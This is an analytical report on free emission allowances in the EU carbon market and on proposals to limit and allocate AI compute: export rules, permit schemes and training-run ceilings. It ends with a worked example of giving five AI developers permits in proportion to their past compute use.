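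The European Parliament backed this change on 22 October by 474 votes to 82, with 28 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. Most Greens voted against it. On 12 November Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal that was more generous than the proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) gives the total as about 121 million allowances, made up of:

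- 88 million available under existing rules
- 28 million that the EU had withheld from plants because they failed to meet conditions, such as acting on energy audits
- 5 million for "highly exposed" industries

The second item weakens the conditions. An individual plant still loses allowances if it ignores its energy audit, but industry as a whole gets them back.

The larger proposal, described in the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), covers the years after 2030 and would also change some rules before then. Free allocation would continue after 2030 on condition that companies invest in cutting emissions. For goods covered by the import charge, the phase-out would slow down and finish in 2038. According to ICAP, these industries would get back 15% of the free allowances they lose to the phase-out from 2028. The cement works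 loses 339,500 allowances to the phase-out in 2030, so it would recover about 51,000 of them, worth €3.8 million.

According to *Out of balance*, an Öko-Institut assessment (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), the proposal would let industries outside the import charge keep their free allowances throughout 2031–40, with no phase-out. Their benchmarks would shrink by at most 2% a year instead of 2.5%, and the buffer that protects industry from the correction factor would grow from 3% to 4% of all allowances. The cap would also fall more slowly, approaching zero in about 2048 instead of in about 2039 as under current law.

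Peter Liese, the member of the European Parliament steering the larger proposal, published a preliminary draft report on 11 September. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), an article for Sandbag, describes the draft as similar in direction to the Commission's text, with more free allocation and more auction revenue for industry. Liese argued that industry needs the money to pay for cleaner plants. The draft does not commit the Parliament.

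Negotiations on the larger proposal were continuing in November. Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk* (2026) reported on 17 November that a leaked compromise text was meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs. The EU is aiming for a final agreement in the first quarter of 2027. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced that governments and the Parliament had reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the import charge.

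| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free allowances end in 2034 for goods under the import charge | Law since 2023 |
| Lower benchmarks for 2026–30 | Law since June 2026 |
| About 121 million extra allowances for 2026–30 | Provisional deal, awaiting formal adoption |
| Stronger import charge | Provisional deal |
| Free allocation after 2030, phase-out delayed to 2038, investment condition | Proposal under negotiation |

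### Paying companies to invest

The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said of the July proposal that "free allocation does not mean free cash" (S&P Global, 2026). From 2031, a company would have to invest an amount equal to the full value of its free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. It would get 80% of the allowances in yearly instalments once regulators had approved its plan. It would get the remaining 20% only after it had made the investment and a verifier had confirmed a "significant emissions reduction" at the plant.

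*Tightening conditionality on free allowances for heavy industry* (Clean Air Task Force, 2026) points out that regulators could not take back the first 80% if a company never made the investment, unless the company moved production outside the EU.

Suppose a chemical works is due 500,000 free allowances a year from 2031 to 2035. At €75 each, they are worth €187.5 million over the five years, so the works must plan to invest that much. If it submits a plan and then does nothing, it keeps €150 million and loses €37.5 million. A manager who cares only about profit would go ahead only if the project on its own would lose less than €37.5 million. In effect, the condition subsidises 20% of the investment, though verification could delay the last allowances until 2037. A company that had already decided to invest would receive all its allowances without changing its plans, as may have happened with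 the refurbished power stations in central and eastern Europe.

The rule on moving abroad is stronger, because a company that must return its free allowances if it leaves has a direct reason to stay.

Governments disagree about the conditions more than about any other part of the reform, according to three EU diplomats cited in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026) after ministers met in Dublin in July. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, wants to abolish even the existing conditions, which can reduce a plant's free allowances by 20%.

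### Does industry need the extension?

Manufacturers argue that they need free allowances because energy prices are high and they face foreign competition. France, Germany, Spain and Estonia made the same argument when they objected to the new heat and fuel benchmarks. The argument is most convincing for industries that the import charge does not cover. For example, a European chemical maker that lost its free allowances would still compete at home with imports that bear no EU carbon cost.

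Steelmakers have a weaker case for now. Neder cites an estimate by the market analysts MEPS International that the import charge added €13 to the price of a tonne of flat steel in January 2026. Sandbag calculates that this was well above the increase in steelmakers' own carbon costs. One month of prices is weak evidence, since many other things affect the price of steel, but the added carbon costs are small so far. Sandbag estimates that the phase-out takes about €230 million worth of free allowances from iron and steel plants in 2026.

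That figure will grow, because the phase-out removes 2.5% of the allocation in 2026 but 48.5% in 2030, about 19 times as much. If output, benchmarks and the allowance price stayed the same, the yearly loss would reach almost €4.5 billion. Sandbag also compares the €230 million with the €776 million that steel projects have received from the EU's Innovation Fund, but those grants went to particular projects over several years and would not offset a yearly loss on that scale. Whether steelmakers can absorb the loss depends mostly on how far the import charge lets them raise prices, and nobody will know that until the charge is much higher.

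Campaigners also object to how the reform would affect the carbon price. Before the proposal appeared, Carbon Market Watch said that "now is not the time to backslide", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Graichen and colleagues calculate that the slower cap, extra allowances for new funds and the existing surplus would leave supply well above demand in the 2030s. If companies gradually used these allowances, emissions in 2040 could be twice that year's cap. Sweden's climate minister, Romina Pourmokhtari, promised to "fight tooth and nail" against the proposal, according to Makuch's *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer* (2026).

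### China and South Korea

China's national scheme began with power stations in 2021 and added steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The environment ministry says the scheme now covers more than 60% of the country's CO2 emissions. Power companies get free allowances equal to their current output multiplied by a benchmark. A power station that doubles its output gets twice as many allowances, so the scheme has limited emissions per unit of electricity but not total emissions.

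The rules were even looser at first for steel, cement and aluminium producers. For 2024, their first compliance year, China's government gave each company allowances equal to its verified emissions, so no company could run short however much it emitted. In August 2025 China's leadership said it would set absolute caps for some industries from 2027 and combine free and paid allowances by 2030.

South Korea's scheme, which started in 2015, treats power companies and manufacturers differently, as the EU does. Power companies paid for 10% of their allocation in the previous period, and under the government's plan for 2026–30 they pay for 15% in 2026 and 50% in 2030. Most other companies pay for 15%, but industries that the government considers at risk of leakage still get their whole allocation free.

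European steelmakers can cite both countries to argue for keeping their own free allowances. That argument fails for sales within Europe, because imported steel faces a carbon charge from which the importer can deduct only a carbon price already paid. An importer buying from a Korean steelmaker that got its allowances free has little to deduct.

### Why the end date keeps moving

Under current law, free allocation for steel and cement ends in 2034 unless the EU changes the law. A similar expiry date ended free allocation for power companies, but when manufacturers asked for an extension, the Commission proposed giving them four more years.

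One difference is that heavy industry organised against power companies' windfalls, whereas the cost of manufacturers' free allowances falls mainly on taxpayers, few of whom notice the lost auction revenue. According to the Commission, free allocation since 2013 has been worth around €255 billion, compared with the €270 billion that auctions have raised.

The correction factor gives manufacturers a reason to oppose each other's demands, since extra allowances for chemicals could mean fewer for steel. Energy-intensive companies worried about this in February, but they asked the EU to avoid triggering the factor rather than to give any industry less. The EU has mostly agreed. The November deal relies on spare and withheld allowances, and the July proposal would enlarge the buffer. Each industry can therefore support the others' requests while giving up little itself.

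Regular reviews give manufacturers many chances to ask for free allowances. The EU updates its benchmarks every five years and its leakage list about every ten, and it revises the whole directive in between. In 2026 these reviews overlapped, which let governments trade their votes on one for concessions in another. Less frequent reviews would give manufacturers fewer chances to ask, but mistakes would take longer to correct, and a benchmark that never changed would soon stop reflecting the cleanest plants.

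The threat to leave also matters, but it can't explain everything. Under both the current law and the proposal, industries with an import charge lose their free allowances sooner than those without one, as they would if leakage were the only concern. But the import charge was supposed to make free allowances unnecessary for sales within Europe, and the Commission proposed the delay during the charge's first year, before anyone could tell how well it worked. A government that refuses an extension takes the blame if a steelworks closes, even one that would have closed anyway, while the cost of granting an unneeded extension is hard to see.

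Delay may also lead to more delay. A steelmaker that expects a looser cap and cheaper allowances has less reason to replace its blast furnaces before 2034. If it is still running them then, it can argue more convincingly that it cannot afford to lose its free allowances.

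## How have governments and researchers proposed to limit and share out AI compute?

The United States has limited how many advanced AI chips some other countries can buy. These export controls do not cap total computing power in the United States or worldwide. Researchers have proposed broader limits, from tradable permits to a ban on large training runs.

### An allocation for each country

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

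The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes a U.S. rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could keep importing American chips with almost no restrictions, while adversaries such as China could import practically none. Each country in between got an allocation of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which could double if its government reached an agreement with Washington.

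The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set these allocations in units of total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,840 (990 × 16). An allocation of 50,000 H100s comes to 792 million units, and a country choosing chips twice as powerful could import only 25,000.

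Unlike grandfathering, the rule ignored past purchases when setting allocations within the middle tier. It also ignored population and wealth, so India started with the same allocation as Iceland. But companies from middle-tier countries that met security and human rights conditions could apply for a special status that exempted their imports from the national allocation.

Cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could get blanket permission to build in most middle-tier countries, subject to percentage limits. An American company could therefore build more abroad if it built more at home. For example, a company with chips equivalent to a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put at most 250,000 outside the group of close allies, and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

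Countries could not trade their allocations, and the US government did not charge for them. If demand in a country exceeded 50,000 chips, the companies that managed to buy some would have owned something scarce without paying extra for the right to import it.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Their main argument, which resembled the one about carbon leakage, was that countries that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Biden officials replied that China could not yet meet its own demand and had few chips to export.

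Nobody found out who was right, because the Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls*. Companies would have had to start complying three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The department had still not formally rescinded the rule in early 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

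### Half of American sales

A volume limit on sales to China followed. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export advanced AI chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for Nvidia's H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance. One of the conditions was a limit on volume:

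maximum shipments to China and Macau = 50% of shipments of the same chip to US customers

Nvidia could ship up to half as many H200s to China and Macau as it had shipped to customers in the United States, so a million American sales would allow 500,000. China's quota therefore depended on how many chips Americans had already bought rather than on China's own past purchases, and it had no fixed total. In April 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to two million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

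The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. A Chinese company that bought H200s could not easily resell them, because BIS still normally refused permission for transfers within China.

The US government collected a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. If two million chips came in at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the tariff would raise $15 billion. An auction of export rights would have raised more if Chinese buyers were willing to pay more, whereas a tariff leaves that extra value with Nvidia or its customers.

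Phillips-Robins and Tan, both at the Carnegie Endowment, think the US government should control the ratio of total American to Chinese computing power instead of sales of one chip. They put the ratio at roughly 10 to 1 and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed stopping exports whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

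Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and China has 1 million. Moolenaar's rule would allow no exports to China until the American stock grew. A target of 8 to 1 would let China have 1.25 million, so it could import 250,000, minus what its own factories produced.

Setting a ratio requires a reliable count of China's chips, but estimates vary widely. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. An H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, so the estimates differ by the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s, well above the 250,000 chips at stake in the example.

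### Free allowances for running models

None of these controls limits what American companies do with chips at home. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme that would limit domestic use, but only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. They considered a cap on training too harmful to research. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent dangerous AI.

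Inference is still a large target. By their figures, OpenAI answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which is not far below the training compute of a leading model.

A regulator would give allowances free to every company above a certain size, using a formula borrowed from emissions trading:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowances, measured in units of electric power. O is its output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure by the number of operations its chips perform. B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is a factor that the regulator sets for each company. C would normally be 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that breaks the rules or abuses a monopoly. Companies could trade their allowances or save them for later years.

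Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 1 and C is 1, so each gets 100 allowances. The first company has efficient data centres and needs only 80, so it can sell 20. The second needs 125, so it is 25 short. It can buy 20 from the first, but together the two companies must still cut their power use by five units.

If both companies double their computation the next year, however, the formula gives them twice as many allowances. This is output-based allocation without a fixed total, as in China's carbon scheme for power stations. Total power use would shrink only if the benchmark fell faster than output grew.

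Counting operations as output also rewards efficient hardware more than efficient models. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for designing models that need less computation. But a company that answered the same questions with half the operations would halve its measured output, and so its future allowances. A regulator could avoid this by measuring output in answers, but answers vary much more than tonnes of steel do.

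Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would use less computation under their scheme. In their model, a company chooses its computation, x, to maximise:

net benefit = −1/xᵏ − a × x + b × (F − x)

The first term represents the model's errors, which shrink as the company uses more computation, and k controls how fast. The cost of an operation is a, the price of permission to perform one is b, and F is the number of operations that the free allowances cover. The best choice is:

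x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Without the scheme, the permit price b is zero, and a company with k = 1 and a = 0.01 uses 10 units of computation. A permit price of 0.01 reduces that to about 7.1. By the independence property, this amount does not depend on F, the number of units the company receives free. A company with 10 free units would sell about 2.9 of them, and one with 5 would buy about 2.1 more.

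The proof covers a single year and takes the permit price, b, and the company's allowances as given. It therefore shows that companies use less of something when it costs more, which would also be true of a tax. It does not show that permits would have a price. If the regulator issued too many, as EU governments did in 2005, b would fall to zero and so would the saving. The proof also does not cover the proposal's own allocation rule, under which more computation now brings more allowances later.

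### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, would cap training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", mainly by their size, and limit the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need tradable permits, and the number would depend on an independent assessment of risk:

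permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose permits for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP cost $1 billion at a multiplier of 1. A developer with strong safeguards might get a multiplier of 0.8 and pay $800 million, while a careless one might get 1.5 and pay $1.5 billion for a run of the same size. The careless developer would have a reason to spend up to $700 million on better safeguards.

The multiplier changes how many runs the cap allows. If the regulator issued permits for ten such runs, developers could carry out twelve at a multiplier of 0.8, but only six at 1.5. A mistake in the risk scores would therefore loosen or tighten the cap for everyone, and developers could gain or lose a lot of money depending on their scores. Christoph compares the method to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and accepts that both can be gamed. Developers might also split a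 large run into pieces to stay below the size threshold.

Christoph mentions auctioning permits and using the revenue to help pay for safety audits and public goods in countries that lack them. This would be unusual, since most emissions schemes that auction permits spend the money at home. Christoph does not settle whether developers would have to buy every permit or get some free, who would run the auction, or how much of the revenue would go abroad.

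### Selling the right to build

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes limiting the growth of the machines themselves. Larsen, Dean and four co-authors wrote it as a detailed story about the next 14 years, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

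Countries in the story cap their production of robots and AI chips so that it grows no more than fourfold a year. Each country sells permits to build them to the highest bidders, who can trade them freely. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the main figures for the United States in 2032:

- a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents
- a price of about $200,000 for each robot permit
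- a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000

Permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That is close to the dividend, without counting revenue from compute permits. If many of the robots had received their permits in earlier years, the revenue in 2032 would be lower. Revenue of $16 trillion is also about half the size of today's US economy, so the dividend depends on economic output growing by more than 80% a year, as the story forecasts. The review's author expects growth of 30 to 60%.

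Other descriptions of the plan give different numbers. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, describe a cap that doubles each year instead of quadrupling. After three years, that cap would be 8 times its starting level, compared with 64 times for one that quadruples. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity mentions a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses how these permits would affect inequality. It treats them as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the machines and earns $1 million from them, while the others earn nothing. If permits take half of this income, the owner keeps $500,000 and each person gets a dividend of $50,000. The owner now has $550,000 and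 everyone else has $50,000, so the income gap has halved, although the owner still owns all the machines.

Growiec and colleagues prefer a policy that gives everyone a share in the machines. Under Plan A, owners would have a reason to lobby for a dividend that grows more slowly than their profits. They do see one advantage of permits over an ordinary tax: a company has fewer ways to avoid paying, because it has to pay before it can build.

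Their comparison with a tax is limited because a cap fixes the number of machines and lets the price vary, whereas a tax fixes the price. The review's author thinks robot permits would cost more than $200,000, but nobody can know the price in advance. If demand for robots were weak, permits would be cheap and the dividend would shrink, perhaps just when people needed it.

The plan's permits might eventually have to cover consumer hardware too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of this hardware approached twice its current level, someone might gather enough of it to train a powerful model unnoticed. Governments could then require permits for consumer chips, or make manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

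### A ceiling on each training run

A government can also limit the size of each training run without limiting how much computing everyone does in total. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft has three levels:

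| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

A ceiling and a shared total can have very different results. If a government allows a total of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and lets companies trade permits, one company could buy them all and train a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent this, but a thousand companies could each train a model at the ceiling and together use 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the shared total.

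Arms control has used both individual ceilings and overall totals. A 1974 treaty limited each American or Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, and the 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. If the main danger comes from the single most powerful AI model, a ceiling on each model addresses it more directly. A shared total makes more sense if the aim is to save electricity or slow the whole industry, and a government could use both.

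Under a ceiling, a regulator hands out no permits, so it needs no baseline and creates no windfall from free permits. Nobody can buy the right to exceed the ceiling either, so a company with an exceptionally valuable use for a larger model would have to ask for an exemption. Under cap-and-trade, it could outbid its rivals for permits.

The draft enforces the ceiling partly by controlling chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, although private companies could still own it. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. At the 30 to 50% of peak speed that large training runs usually achieve, 10²⁴ operations would take at least four years.

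DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and today's leading models have used hundreds of times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it this low because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. They use an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also bans some AI research and lets officials change the ceiling.

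Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Christoph's risk multiplier has the same problem. An assessor could inspect a developer's security and safeguards in advance, so the multiplier would probably depend more on the company than on the model.

A compute ceiling can still favor past users. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty would let people keep running those models but would ban further training of them above 10²³ FLOP. A company that had trained a large model before the treaty could therefore keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not train one of the same size.

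### Who would get the first permits?

| Scheme | What it limits | Who gets the rights | Tradable? | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip imports by middle-tier countries | Each country, in equal amounts | No | Chip sellers |
| January 2026 export rule | H200-class chips sold to China and Macau | Licensed exporters, up to half of US shipments | No | Chip sellers, and the US government through a 25% tariff |
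| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference | Large AI companies, free, by formula | Yes | Companies with allowances to spare |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted compute for large training runs | Developers, at least partly by auction | Yes | Safety audits and public goods in countries that lack them |
| Plan A | Growth in chips and robots | The highest bidders in each country | Yes | Citizens |
| Scher and colleagues | Size of each training run | Anyone below the ceiling, with approval above 10²² FLOP | No | Nobody, since there are no permits to sell |

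Christoph's proposal leaves the most undecided. Bornstein and Bedi give a full formula, but a regulator would still have to choose the benchmark, each company's factor and the year in which to measure output. The company factor could invite the kind of lobbying that produced about 30 special provisions in the Acid Rain Program. The formula also gives nothing to a company with no output yet, unless the regulator adds a reserve.

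Plan A specifies how companies within a country get permits but not how large each country's initial cap should be. The review's author sees no obvious rule that both the United States and China would accept. If every cap grew fourfold a year from the country's existing stock, a country that started with ten times as many chips as another would always be allowed ten times as many. That would be grandfathering between countries, even if each auctioned all its permits at home.

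Plan A's permits are also for building new machines, so companies would presumably keep the chips they already had without paying. That advantage would fade quickly if the total stock grew fourfold a year, since the original chips would make up a quarter of it after one year and about 6% after two. If the cap hardly grew, companies could keep their early lead for as long as their chips lasted.

A scheme can also favour past users without issuing permits. Dean and Larsen's plan would cut the share of computing that goes to making models more capable. If it set the same percentage for every company, a company with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as much of this work.

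## What would follow if AI companies received compute permits in proportion to past use?

A government that capped AI compute could give companies free permits in proportion to their past use, as most EU governments did for carbon emissions in 2005. No government has tried this with compute, but we can now use estimates of the leading developers' compute use to work out roughly who would gain.

### Sharing out five million permits

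Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The example below adds these assumptions:

- A cap takes effect in January 2026 and covers only these five companies.
- It covers all their AI computing, including research, training and answering customers' requests, because the estimates do not separate these uses.
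- One permit lets its holder run one H100-equivalent for a year. The government issues 5 million, about 18% fewer than the companies would need to keep running everything they had.
- All permits are free, in proportion to Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025.
- Permits trade at $5,000 each, or about 57 cents per hour of use. This price is invented.

The formula is:

free permits = 5 million × company's past use / past use of all five companies

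| Company | Use in December 2025 | Share | Free permits | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 1,422,000 | $7.1 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 1,292,000 | $6.5 billion |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 971,000 | $4.9 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 813,000 | $4.1 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 502,000 | $2.5 billion |

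Suppose a new company wants to run 100,000 H100-equivalents. It has no past use, so it has to buy 100,000 permits for $500 million a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites August 2025 surveys showing long-term rents of $1.30–1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. At $1.40, renting the chips would cost $1.2 billion a year, and the permits would add about 40% to that.

Compute has since become more expensive. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, which would cover about 46,000 H100-equivalents at Google's rate. Permits for them would cost Reflection $230 million a year on top of its rent, an increase of 13%.

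OpenAI bears the same $5,000 opportunity cost for each permit it uses. But it starts the year with permits worth $7.1 billion, while the newcomer has to raise $500 million before it has any customers.

The dollar figures all rise and fall with the assumed permit price. At $20,000 a permit, the five companies would receive permits worth $100 billion a year and the newcomer would pay $2 billion.

The shares are uncertain too. Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on indirect evidence such as electricity capacity and spending. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the other estimates are right, DeepMind's allocation could be from 0.9 million to 1.8 million permits, a difference worth more than $4 billion a year. A regulator would need to obtain and check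 the companies' own records.

### Which year should count?

Computing power for leading AI models doubles every six months, according to an Epoch AI figure that Growiec and colleagues cite. At that rate, the relation between an old baseline and present use is:

baseline use / present use = (1/2)^(age of baseline in months / 6)

If a company's compute use quadruples every year, a one-year-old baseline reflects a quarter of its present use, and a two-year-old baseline reflects one sixteenth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew at about this pace, rising roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

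An old baseline would do harm only if companies had grown at different rates, because the regulator scales all the claims to fit the cap. In 2025 Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold and SpaceXAI's about threefold. The next table divides the same 5 million permits using Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024.

| Company | Permits with 2024 baseline | Permits with 2025 baseline | Yearly gain or loss from using 2024 |
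|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,317,000 | 1,422,000 | −$0.5 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1,432,000 | 1,292,000 | +$0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | 713,000 | 971,000 | −$1.3 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 846,000 | 813,000 | +$0.2 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 692,000 | 502,000 | +$1.0 billion |

Anthropic would lose more than a quarter of its permits if the baseline moved by one year. A company that did not exist in the baseline year would get none. xAI, now SpaceXAI, was founded in 2023 and was using about 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, but it would have received no permits under a 2022 baseline.

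A future baseline avoids this problem but gives companies a reason to add computing capacity. Suppose the government announces in January that this year's use will determine free permits for the following five years. A small company that rents one more H100-equivalent gains about 0.8 permits a year, worth $20,400 over five years, ignoring interest. Renting the chip for the baseline year costs about $12,300 at $1.40 an hour, so the company makes about $8,100 even if the chip does nothing useful.

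OpenAI gains less, about $2,300 per chip, because each chip it adds also reduces the share of permits it gets for its existing use. If all five companies doubled their use, each would get the same number of permits as before, but together they would have spent $75 billion on extra compute and sped up AI development, even if the government had wanted to slow it.

High rents would dampen this race. Renting a chip at $4.50 an hour costs $39,400 for the year, more than the value of the permits it would earn. But permits might be worth more than $5,000 in a market that tight. Cement companies made extra clinker in 2012, which shows that firms will run equipment at a loss when the permits are valuable enough.

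The safest baseline is therefore a recent period that ended before the government announced the cap. Records are less of a problem than they were for EU governments in 2004, since cloud companies already track use by the GPU-hour, as Christoph points out.

### Chips owned, chips rented or models trained?

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If past use were credited to the owner of the chips, Google would receive permits for the chips that Anthropic rents from it. Anthropic would then depend on a direct competitor for both the chips and the right to run them.

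Counting use is also difficult because the company using a set of chips can change. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had about 276,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI used them all. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. A December 2025 baseline would give SpaceXAI about 225,000 permits, worth $1.1 billion a year, for machines that Anthropic now runs. Anthropic would have to buy those permits or equivalent ones.

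A regulator would also have to decide who counts as the user when one company runs another's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute that Epoch AI estimates is up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Crediting all of that compute to OpenAI would raise its allocation by about 240,000 permits, worth $1.2 billion a year, taken from the other four companies. OpenAI does not control this compute and can't move it to research, which is a good reason to leave it out of OpenAI's total.

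If the cap applies only to training, counting past training runs would make a company's allocation depend on when its runs finished, because they are few and irregular. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year. A company that finished a big model in December would get many permits for that year, while one that finished in January would get few.

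Final training runs are also a small part of the work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Some large models are never released. In 2025 Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, but it did not release the model.

A broader baseline could count all research and training but leave out compute that serves customers. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on them. If Anthropic's share was 60%, which is a guess, this baseline would shrink OpenAI's lead over it from 46% to 22%. Companies would then argue over how to classify any workload that could fit either category.

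GPU-hours billed to the company that controls the work are probably the best measure for a cap on use. They cover both rented and owned chips, and a regulator can check the developer's figures against the cloud company's.

### Would free permits raise prices?

Free permits made electricity more expensive, and the same reasoning applies to AI. OpenAI would use 710,000 permits, about half its total, to serve customers. If it added their full value to its prices, customers would pay about $3.6 billion more a year. It would lose some sales, so not all of this would be profit.

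Some evidence suggests that scarce compute raises prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributes the shortage mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear whether AI developers would pass the cost of permits on to their customers. Growiec and colleagues suggest that the industry still keeps its prices low to grow. Customers can also switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

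Compute differs from electricity in that the developers who would receive the permits mostly do not own the machines. Suppose running an H100-equivalent for a year is worth $12,300 to a developer, which is what it costs to rent. If the developer also needs a $5,000 permit, it will pay only $7,300 to rent the chip. Some of the chips' value would therefore shift from cloud companies to whoever received the permits.

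Rents would probably fall by less than that, because the owners could find other customers. The five developers were using about 6.1 million of an estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. But every idle chip rented to a company outside the cap would undo some of the reduction. A cap on five companies would need a rule for any other company that grew large enough to compete with them.

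Free permits would add to an advantage that established companies already have. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) models the costs of running AI and concludes that incumbents keep a lasting edge from hardware they bought when memory was cheap. Even in 2027, the best year for newcomers in its analysis, the cost gap is 1.9 to 2 times. This is a scenario, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

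Bornstein and Bedi defend free permits by arguing that AI companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". They offer no evidence for this, and free permits would discourage a company from moving only if it lost them by leaving. The company would also have to find a country with enough chips and electricity, though a developer that rents its compute can move more easily than a steelworks.

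### A market with five traders

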